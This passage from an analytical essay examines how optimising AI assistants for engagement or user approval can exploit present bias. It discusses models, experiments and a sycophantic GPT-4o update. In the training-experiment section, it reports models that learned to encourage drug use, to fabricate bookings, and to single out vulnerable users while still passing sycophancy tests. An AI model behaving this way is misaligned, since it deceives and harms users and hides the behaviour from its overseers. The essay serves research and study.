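Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the welfare of a visit would be negative, the user stays away. The table shows what happens as p rises, with v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance p of impulsive control | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
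| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 5 | 11.5 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

If a platform gradually made its content more moreish, visits would nearly triple in length, and then users would quit altogether. Visits are longest, at 15 items, at the point where a visit is worth nothing to the user. The model gives one explanation of why a very heavy user might suddenly delete their account.

Session length alone can't reveal the problem. With p at 0.8, the user consumes nine items and gets a welfare of 6. If the platform instead keeps p at 0 and holds the user's real interest for longer, with q at 8/9, the user still consumes nine items but gets a welfare of 18.

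Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement leaves users worse off than the best available content, it must either have a higher p, or hold people's interest for longer (a higher q) while giving them less per item (a lower v). The second case doesn't require impulsiveness. For example, a series of instructional videos may keep someone watching because it takes ten episodes to explain what a good video could explain in five minutes.

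They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Some moreishness can be good for users when it comes with more enjoyable content. If v in the example rose from 3 to 4 as p went from 0 to 1, welfare would peak with p at about 0.55, but engagement would peak at about 0.94, where welfare is again zero.

The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured p for a chatbot. It treats the reflective system's preferences as the user's real ones, which doesn't fit every account of considered interests. Unlike the present-biased student in the flattery example, who compares tonight with tomorrow and gives tomorrow too little weight, the impulsive user makes no comparison, so an interruption helps. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks, and checking whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer or whether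 fewer people visit. But a survey at the end of a session is still a near-term rating.

### Users who push back, and items that tempt them

Users may be able to steer a system by refusing what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who try this. In one example, a therapy chatbot has an affirming mode that prolongs conversations but may delay progress. The user's reflective system decides whether to engage with a mode, and their impulsive system decides for how long. Turning down the affirming mode teaches the algorithm what the user wants, but the user gives up some benefit each time.

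When other users' behaviour has pulled the algorithm firmly towards the tempting mode, steering it towards the better mode is worthwhile only for a user who looks more than r_b/(r_b − r_a) interactions ahead. The benefit of the better mode is r_b, and that of the tempting mode is r_a. If r_b is 3 and r_a is 2, the user must look more than three interactions ahead. If r_a is 2.7 instead, the user must look more than ten ahead, because each improvement is smaller and takes longer to make up for the effort. Users who look less far ahead give in to the tempting mode, and the algorithm goes on serving what holds them longest.

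A button for signalling disinterest helps users steer the algorithm, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If the tempting mode holds people for twice as long and pressing the button carries a penalty of 0.1, users in the harder case need to look about six interactions ahead instead of ten. Someone with strong present bias may still not look that far ahead. Shirali also assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm has already worked out how users behave, so steering a real algorithm is probably harder.

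Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model what people choose rather than how long they stay. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants to get from it, and a separate temptation value. The user picks the item with the highest score:

Score = w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation

Ratings follow the same formula, but Anwar and colleagues assume that w is larger for ratings than for choices, because rating something usually takes more thought. In their simulations, w is typically about 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings. With those weights, if a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a silly clip has an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 9, a person would choose the clip (7.5 to 3.5) but rate the documentary higher (6.5 to 4.5).

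Adding an option can therefore harm the user. In standard models of choice, people can ignore a recommendation they don't want, but in this model they will choose a single sufficiently tempting item over everything else, however bad it is for them.

Recommending only the most enriching items doesn't solve the problem either, because people may not choose them. If the user's alternative is scrolling through social media (enrichment 1, temptation 5, score 4), they will choose that over the documentary. But they will choose a popular science programme (enrichment 6, temptation 4, score 4.5) over social media. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, in each round, whatever gives the user the most expected enrichment given their likely alternatives. Under this policy, the system should show something dull, or nothing, to a student who would otherwise be revising.

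In their simulations with 1,000 users, this policy beat recommending by ratings, clicks, enrichment or temptation alone. They also tried it on film ratings from the MovieLens website, but they had to simulate which films people clicked on, and they assumed that temptation doesn't affect ratings. So the results don't test whether ratings are more reflective than choices. That seems plausible for someone who has just watched a whole film, but less so for someone who taps a heart seconds after reading a message. Even if ratings do put a weight of 0.75 on enrichment, a worthless item with a temptation above 26 would get a higher rating than the documentary, and an optimiser with a wide enough range of items would find it.

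### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such outputs in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the team trained the model on the rated conversations, then used the new version to generate the next batch.

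They built four settings, which involve different causes of misplaced approval:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of being encouraged.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and approved of hearing that their trip was booked.
- In political conversations, users approved of agreement with their views, however extreme.
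- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation.

The original model behaved well in almost all conversations, apart from some of the political and advice ones. Within a few rounds of training, it began to encourage drug use, invent bookings and leave out the risks of smoking. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

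Williams and colleagues list myopia as one reason users give bad feedback, along with a desire for validation, limited knowledge and deliberate misuse. Their therapy setting comes closest to present bias, though a simulated user who approves of being encouraged to take drugs may just want validation. In their booking setting, approval depends instead on the user's false belief.

The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users gave harmful feedback. The model learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

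In the advice setting, the trained model influenced the users who would rate it. It raised the share who tried the harmful thing, and those users then gave it better ratings. But the model put them in a better mood rather than making them more biased, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. They also trained the model to look only one or two messages ahead. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. Evidence that a chatbot gradually makes its users more biased is still missing. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a loop in which agreeable replies bring users back and lead them to reveal more, which makes them easier to manipulate, but only as a possible mechanism to test.

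Selection also caused the increase in goodbyes in Meta's live test with heart reactions. That test involved real users, but the quirk behind the goodbyes was much less harmful than the ones in the simulations.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when the model can't tell which users have the bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of such users from 0% to 50%. They tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask the community to vote on whether they were in the wrong in a dispute.

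The original model told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left the figure at 34% to 36%, and each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix raised it by three to four points. Asking the model to say if they were wrong gave people almost no protection, since false reassurance rose by 11 points among those at fault who asked and by 13 points among those who did not.

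The trained models could still identify who was at fault about as well as before, but they were readier to take everyone's side. When the model was shown during training what each user wanted, it behaved more like the one in the 2024 experiment. It sided with at least 96% of the people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of the others. Hiding the bias from the model therefore spreads some of the harm to everyone, instead of leaving most of it with the people who have the bias. The users were again simulated, and Zhang and colleagues studied only judgements about interpersonal disputes.

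### When optimisation leaves the bias alone

The third premise of the argument, that optimisation finds the gap between approval and considered interests and widens it, doesn't always hold.

Optimising for approval does little to exploit present bias when the available outputs differ little in the harm they do later. Someone choosing between two clear and accurate explanations of a tax form will do about equally well with either, and present bias hardly affects the ranking. A large share of ordinary requests to an assistant are probably like this. Exploitation is most plausible when the pleasant answer and the useful answer differ, as with requests for feedback on a business plan or for company late at night.

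A narrow search can also protect people. If the student's assistant could only choose from a fixed set of replies, none of which flattered with a strength above 6, its ratings would be a good guide. But a general-purpose chatbot can write almost anything, and a more capable one can write more effective flattery, so developers can't rely on the worst replies being unavailable.

Developers often limit how far training departs from the original model by adding a KL penalty, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old ones. A heavier penalty corresponds to a smaller s in the table of training strengths, and little went wrong there at a strength of 1. It also helps if the original model rarely produces harmful outputs. If the strong flattery had started at one output in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, it would have reached only about 4% at a strength of 10.

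Such a limit makes the change smaller but doesn't correct its direction. Han and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used KL penalties and still got the effects they reported. When Zhang and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from the original, the ones trained with more validation-seekers still sided with more people who were at fault.

Other training signals can help more, because they can change which output scores highest. Suppose a developer could estimate considered value accurately and averaged that estimate with the student's rating. The combined score would behave like a rating with a β of 0.85 instead of 0.7, and flattery would need a strength above 16 to beat tutoring. In practice, the other signal is often another quick judgement, such as an annotator's view of which reply is more helpful, and it may share some of the user's bias.

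The signal must also apply to the conversations where the problem arises. Williams and colleagues mixed in general safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, which improved scores on standard tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also had another model veto harmful conversations before training. That often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, which the veto often missed. Han and colleagues trained for hearts and helpfulness on separate sets of prompts, and suggest instead rewarding a likely heart only when the same reply scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then get no reward, even if it attracted many hearts.

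## What people's ratings of AI assistants show

Most of the users in those training experiments were language models playing a role. Real people's ratings are harder to interpret because nobody has specified in advance what the raters want or what is good for them. Several studies have compared ratings with some other measure of how well a reply served the person, and the ratings tend to favour replies that look worse by that measure. The reason is much less clear, and hardly any of the evidence points specifically to present bias.

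### Five causes of misplaced approval

There are at least five reasons people might approve of a reply that serves them badly. For each reason, the last column gives a change that should lower the rating if that reason is correct.

| Cause | Why the rating is high | What should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The person thinks the reply is accurate or the advice sound | Correcting the belief |
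| Enjoyment of flattery | Praise and agreement are pleasant, even for someone who sees through them | Asking how useful the reply was instead of how much they liked it |
| Present bias | The person knows the later cost but gives it too little weight because the benefit is immediate | Asking well before the benefit arrives, or after it has passed |
| A wish to defer | The person wants somebody else to decide | Perhaps nothing, unless they come to regret handing over the decision |
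| Selection | The people who leave ratings are unusual, or rate only unusual conversations | Asking a random sample of users |

Ratings can mislead a developer even when each one is sincere and well informed. If only delighted users rate an assistant, the average will overstate how satisfied users are. Wanting to defer to an assistant often isn't a mistake either, since people are better off leaving some decisions to doctors and accountants. More than one cause can also affect the same rating, since someone who believes false praise usually enjoys it too.

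### An update that users liked

Before releasing a new version of a ChatGPT model, OpenAI tries it on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how much they use it. These results were good for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, as were most of the offline tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said that this one "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings.

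The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company could see by Sunday that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

The favourable ratings came from a small test group, and the later feedback came from a service that about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI has published no ratings from the same users at both points, so although this looks like a case of people approving at first and regretting it later, nobody outside the company can tell how many changed their minds.

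The staff's doubts also count against an explanation based on delayed consequences, because staff noticed the problem while trying the model, before any of its advice could have gone wrong. If an attentive person can spot sycophancy immediately, the test users who liked the model probably either missed it or didn't mind it, which suggests false belief or enjoyment of flattery. The model's tendency to urge impulsive actions was the behaviour closest to present bias, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happened or how users rated those responses.

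In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help when users' immediate approval differs from their considered interests for a reason that fades with time, such as present bias. It would help less when the reason is a false belief that the user never discovers is false.

### Half a million rated conversations

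The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic's assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or what happened next.

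Language models read the conversations to protect privacy. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant exchanges, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In its summary of the research, Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears they have a rare disease because of some generic symptoms. The grade is "none" if Claude mentions that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the diagnosis without caveats. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

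Sharma and colleagues applied the method to two sets of conversations. The first was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, which they used to estimate how common the problem is. The second was a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation could distort | Frequency of severe cases | Ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where the user showed signs of being affected |
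|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and the three kinds together in at most about one in 700. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. So for most of what people ask Claude to do, this study gives no reason to distrust their approval. The absolute numbers are still large, since an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

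The row for beliefs fits the first cause in the list. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Most of them said they still believed the theories and expressed no regret. A person in that position has no reason to press thumbs-down, either that day or a year later.

The row for actions looks more like present bias, because users approved first and regretted it later. Typically, they had sent a partner, ex-partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then wrote things like "I should have listened to my intuition". But present bias requires them to have known the message's drawbacks when they sent it, and they seem to have learned only afterwards that it would be badly received or that it didn't sound like them. A wrong forecast explains that, as does a wish to have someone else find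 the words.

The contrast in the last column also partly results from the method. The signs that a user had adopted a belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", while the signs of a distorted action or value judgement often included regret. People who have just thanked Claude are much more likely to press thumbs-up than people who have just told it that they regret listening to it. The high and low ratings also come from different conversations, so they don't show anybody changing their mind. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found no users who showed signs of having had a value judgement distorted, so the ratings for that category may rest on few cases.

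The finding that potentially harmful conversations get better ratings than average is better supported, though selection could account for some of it. Anthropic points out that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Users may give a thumbs-down for a plain failure, such as code that doesn't run, and a sympathetic chat about a break-up can't fail in that way. Such chats would then get better ratings than average even if users had no preference for being misled. But Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across all subject areas, so differences in topic can't fully explain it. However, they had no way of knowing how the same users would have rated a better reply.

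Users mostly got what they asked for. They wrote "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and accepted the result with little resistance. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and the data do not distinguish this from the other causes.

### Whether a reward model shares the preference

A developer who trained on the raw ratings would reward these conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invites a disempowering answer, for example by seeking confirmation of a claim or asking to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to get such an answer and generated 32 replies to each.

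They then applied best-of-N selection to larger and larger batches of these replies. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed, so the reward model neither amplified nor corrected the preference visible in users' ratings.

The paper's examples raise doubts about what the test counts as harmful. In one, a user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. and has a report due at 5 asks Claude to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop and eat at once, then work for 45 minutes. Another also tells them to eat first, but adds that they know their own situation best. The reward model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14, and Sharma and colleagues count the first as disempowering. Yet the user had asked for a decision, and the advice is good. Their approval would be hard to call misplaced under any of the usual accounts of considered interests. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that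 their grader sometimes judged identical advice differently depending on whether the reply included a phrase like "you know best", so some of the replies it flagged were probably decisive rather than harmful.

### Flattering advice, and a misread percentage

Researchers can avoid the problem of selection by running experiments in which they choose who sees which reply. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 chatbots endorse what a user has done or plans to do, then ran three experiments on how such endorsement affects people.

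The article says that the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but its figures are differences in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took the 49% to mean that a chatbot is 49 per cent more likely than a person to agree. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the article's chart shows how far each chatbot was above that level. The Decoder reads these gaps as ranging from 38 percentage points for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most.

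On these requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The chatbots' rate was on average 48 percentage points higher, at about 87%, more than twice the rate for people. A 48 per cent increase would have brought it only to 58%. The 49 in the headline matches the average of this result and those for two other sets of prompts, 51 and 47, and may come from it. One of those sets consisted of posts from the Reddit forum that Zhang and colleagues used, written by people whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. The chatbots took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

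The 87% figure leaves out replies that took no clear side. The typical model clearly endorsed or criticized the person's actions in only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The human replies used for comparison came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. These commenters and columnists may be blunter than most people's friends.

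In two of the experiments, a total of 1,605 Americans imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set up either to back them or to disagree with them. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version on seven-point scales.

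| | Imagined dispute, varying the tone | Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People liked the flattering reply more and were less inclined to apologise after reading it. In letters they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

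The false belief that a flattering chatbot is objective probably explains a good part of this. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, people who thought their adviser more objective were also swayed more. PsyPost reports similar results from three experiments by Steve Rathje and his colleagues, in which people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as biased. Telling people where a reply came from is not enough to correct such beliefs. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated a reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

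A present-biased person would also like these replies, because an apology is unpleasant today and the repaired friendship comes later. But the flattered participants had also become more convinced that they had nothing to apologise for, and someone who believed that would be equally pleased with the reply even without present bias. Nobody varied how soon the apology would have to be made, or checked whether the participants foresaw the possible harm to themselves from skipping it.

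Cheng and colleagues asked people for ambiguous conflicts of their own, so that opinions could move in either direction, and had no independent verdict on who was right. Some of the people who left more sure of themselves may therefore have been correct. The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised or were glad of what they had done a month later.

All three experiments also compared endorsement only with disapproval, omitting neutral replies because people tended to read them as agreement. The higher ratings might therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants trusted a chatbot that gave both sides and one that reinforced their views more than one that opposed them. If that result is general, a developer could avoid most of the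 loss of approval that honesty causes without resorting to flattery.

### Choosing between agreeable and challenging chatbots

Each person in the experiments published in *Science* saw only one kind of reply. In the 2026 paper *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to.

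A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected if people had picked at random. The order in which people tried the chatbots made no difference. Participants in the 2026 study also gave reasons for their choice. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their chatbot understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that theirs was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

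People seem to have picked the agreeable chatbot more because they enjoyed it than because they held a false belief about it, since they didn't claim that its advice was better. Similarly, in month-long trials by Kirk and colleagues, people found warm models more engaging but no more helpful. This fits less well with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people rated flattering replies as higher quality. Perhaps people who have just tried a challenging chatbot can recognise flattery, while those who see only one reply mistake flattery for good advice. People may also be wrong to feel understood, if the chatbot would have agreed with anyone.

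The study's title names two drawbacks: dealing with other people comes to feel more effortful and less satisfying. These build up over time, so participants choosing after three short chats could not have felt them yet and probably didn't expect them. Their choice is therefore little evidence of how heavily they would weigh a later drawback they did foresee.

Enjoyment and false belief can also reinforce each other. In *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that training chatbots for warmth lowered their accuracy by up to 30% and made them 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. A developer who rewards a friendly tone because people enjoy it may also make the chatbot less accurate.

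ChatGPT users have posted mixed accounts of sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some who lost their motivation once they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Their approval ended when the belief was corrected, which is consistent with the table of causes. Another user described an article about a woman going through a divorce who found ChatGPT's therapy helpful even though it only flattered her and never challenged her. That case is second-hand, and people who post about sycophancy have thought about it more than most, so these posts don't show how common either reaction is.

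### Where approval and benefit agree

A chatbot can also earn a high rating by helping people, without flattering them. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that tries to change how people think about a break-up, and found a lasting reduction in distress. The 94 people who rated the chatbot gave it an average of 7.9 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. The 109 people in the control group, who only answered survey questions in an app, gave that experience an average of 5.8. Of the chatbot's users, 62% reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19% of the control group. A week later, the figures among those who replied were 56% and 23%.

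So people can warmly approve of a conversation that questions their beliefs and leaves them less distressed. But they rated the chatbot only on the day they talked to it, so the trial can't show whether their approval lasted. The control group had no chatbot to talk to, so the trial also can't show whether people would have rated a flattering chatbot even higher.

Validation can also be useful. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for coping with stress, one participant learned nothing new but valued the confirmation that "there isn't something I'm missing". That confirmation is accurate for someone who has already tried everything sensible. Another participant got "lots of validation" but thought it might have been better to be challenged. If both gave the chatbot a thumbs-up, the second out of politeness, the training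 data would record the same rating for each.

Dedicated therapy chatbots have a longer record. *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, a research review, reports that programs such as Woebot and Wysa reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. It also lists sycophantic validation and over-reliance among the things that hold people back.

Whether people benefit from a chatbot's emotional support may depend on whether they chose it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some had to discuss personal matters, some had to discuss impersonal ones, and some could choose their topics. Emotional support was better only for those who chose it, although it also shifted the preferences of people who hadn't. Ratings from people who seek out emotional conversations would therefore be a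 poor guide to how a chatbot should treat everyone else. Conversely, trials that assign the topic may miss a benefit to people who would have chosen emotional conversations.

Much of the research on everyday advice finds neither clear harm nor clear benefit. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work showing that people readily follow personal advice from AI systems but feel no better for it. They argue that single-session tests are bound to miss effects that build up over many conversations, including harms such as regret, hardened beliefs and growing reliance, and benefits such as progress towards a goal.

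### An experiment that would isolate present bias

None of these studies isolates present bias, because people without it could have produced every result above. Of the other explanations, false belief has the strongest evidence, followed by enjoyment of agreement. The Claude data could plausibly reflect a wish to defer, and selection affects any rating that people leave by choice. Present bias may well also contribute, since it appears consistently in experiments on effort and consumption.

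To find it, researchers would need the same informed person to rate the same reply before it takes effect, as it takes effect, and later. A suitable reply would be one that people can read on Monday but benefit from only on Wednesday. A flattering reply would be a poor choice because people enjoy it as soon as they read it.

Suppose participants agree to do 30 minutes of tedious transcription on Wednesday evening. When they sit down to do it, an assistant either tells them to start or gives them the evening off and moves the work to Thursday, when it will take 45 minutes. Participants know these terms from the beginning, so they have no false belief to correct. Both replies are equally friendly and definite, which holds flattery and deference constant. Everyone has to rate both replies, so selection can't distort the result.

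The table shows what different people would say about the evening off. It uses the numbers from the late-night chat, a benefit of 6 that night and a loss of 8 the next day, and assumes that people looking back weigh both equally. The second row covers a version of the experiment in which participants don't know the terms. Only the participants in the first row are present-biased.

| | Monday | Wednesday evening | A week later |
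|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, with a β of 0.7 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2 |
| False belief that the cost will be 4 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| An unusually tiring Wednesday, which raises the benefit to 9 | −2 | +1 | +1 |

Only the present-biased person rates the evening off badly, then well, then badly again. Studies that compare a rating at the moment with one given in hindsight couldn't tell the first two rows apart, because approval turns into disapproval in both. Comparing only Monday with Wednesday would confuse the first row with the third, where the person had good reason to change their mind. Strack and Taubinsky objected to the snack experiment on similar grounds.

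The timing of the last rating matters. On Thursday, halfway through the extra work, a present-biased person would judge the evening off too harshly because the work is what they are experiencing at that moment. After a week, both the evening and the work are over. Waiting much longer introduces other changes, since people's regrets about work and pleasure seem to shift over the years.

Faulty memory could still distort the comparison. Someone who was exhausted on Wednesday may have forgotten that a week later and blame themselves for being lazy, which would make the third row look like the first. It would help to ask people each time how much the difference between the replies is worth to them in money paid later, as Strack and Taubinsky describe. Some participants should also give only the Wednesday rating, in case being asked on Monday makes people stick to their first answer.

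Such an experiment would need only about 200 people, each giving all three ratings, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two of the ratings. Applying the result to ordinary conversations would take more work, because a user chatting late at night hasn't been told the terms in advance and has usually asked for the company.

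## Commitment devices and conflicting instructions

The transcription experiment would ask people to rate the same evening off at three different times. Some people already expect their judgement to change over time and take precautions. They delete an app from their phone, or buy a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon so that they can't eat too much. An AI assistant can serve the same purpose if its user tells it on Sunday what to refuse on Friday. If the user then asks for it on Friday anyway, the assistant has conflicting instructions from the same person.

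### Why anyone would pay for fewer options

A sophisticated person expects to give in to the late-night chat. A day ahead, they value it at −1.4, so they would give up to 1.4 in value for something that blocks it.

A naive person dislikes the prospect just as much, but expects to turn the chat down. They think a block would prevent nothing and might get in the way if a friend needed to talk, so they would not pay for one and might refuse it even if it were free. Laibson (2018) said in a lecture that "Naïve agents prefer freedom". People who foresee only part of their bias also prefer freedom if they still expect to refuse the chat, so people who would benefit from a block may not want one.

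### Locked savings, smoking deposits and phone limits

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 clients a savings account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only attraction. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, deaths in the family and moving away. Of the clients offered the account, 202 (28%) opened it.

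A year later, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in a control group. The difference was about four-fifths of clients' earlier savings, though the estimate is imprecise. Another group had received a visit encouraging them to save in ordinary accounts. Average savings rose more in the offer group than in this group, but the difference could be due to chance. Clients assigned to the offer were still more likely than those in this group to have raised their savings by at least a fifth.

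Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, but there was no clear link among men. Some women may have wanted to keep money away from husbands or relatives, a motive unrelated to self-control. Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were no more likely to sign up than single women, which counts against the explanation about husbands but not the one about relatives.

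Family pressure is a weaker explanation for why smokers stake money on quitting. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested such a deposit with the same bank and a sample of 2,000 smokers. Those who signed up paid money into an account for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back without interest if they passed, and the bank gave it to charity if they failed. Of the 781 smokers who were offered the account, 83 (11%) accepted. They staked about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

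Six months after the contracts ended, the researchers gave everyone they could find a surprise test with no deposit at stake. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. The control group's pass rate was between 9% and 15%, depending on how one counts people who missed the test.

It is less clear that the deposits were responsible. In the largest wave of the experiment, counting everyone who missed the test as a smoker, 10.7% of those who had turned the contract down passed, compared with 8.5% of the control group. Nine in ten people offered the contract turned it down, so they account for about two-thirds of the gap between everyone offered it and the control group, although they had staked no money. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have prompted some people to try quitting, but the difference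 could also be due to chance. Bank staff also made weekly visits to most of those who signed up to collect their deposits, and the research centre J-PAL's summary of the trial, *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, notes that nobody knows how much the visits contributed.

The evidence closest to chatbot use comes from phones. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen 60% could also use it to set daily limits on other apps, with changes taking effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 78% of them set limits tight enough to bind and kept them until the final weeks. Their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three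 weeks.

Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature would have achieved less if they had not first asked people about their ideal screen time and encouraged them to set limits to match. It is also unclear how much the limits benefited people. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports an estimated effect on well-being of 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

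### Why so few people buy a lock

In these experiments, researchers offered people commitment devices. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observes that markets have produced very few such devices without the involvement of behavioural economists or their students. This is odd if present bias is common. He argues that a commitment device is often worse than the problem it solves, even for someone who foresees the problem perfectly.

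Suppose someone has a one-hour form to fill in. The effort will cost them between $0 and $40, depending on how busy they are, and they learn the figure only on the day. Each day of delay costs $5. They can commit to doing it tomorrow or stay free to pick a day. The table applies Laibson's model to this example, using his illustrative numbers.

| | Does the form when the effort costs | Average effort | Average cost of delay | Total |
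|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound to do it tomorrow | Any amount | $20.00 | $0.00 | $20.00 |
| Free, with a β of 0.7 | Under $14.68 | $7.34 | $8.63 | $15.97 |
| Free, with no present bias | Under $20.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |

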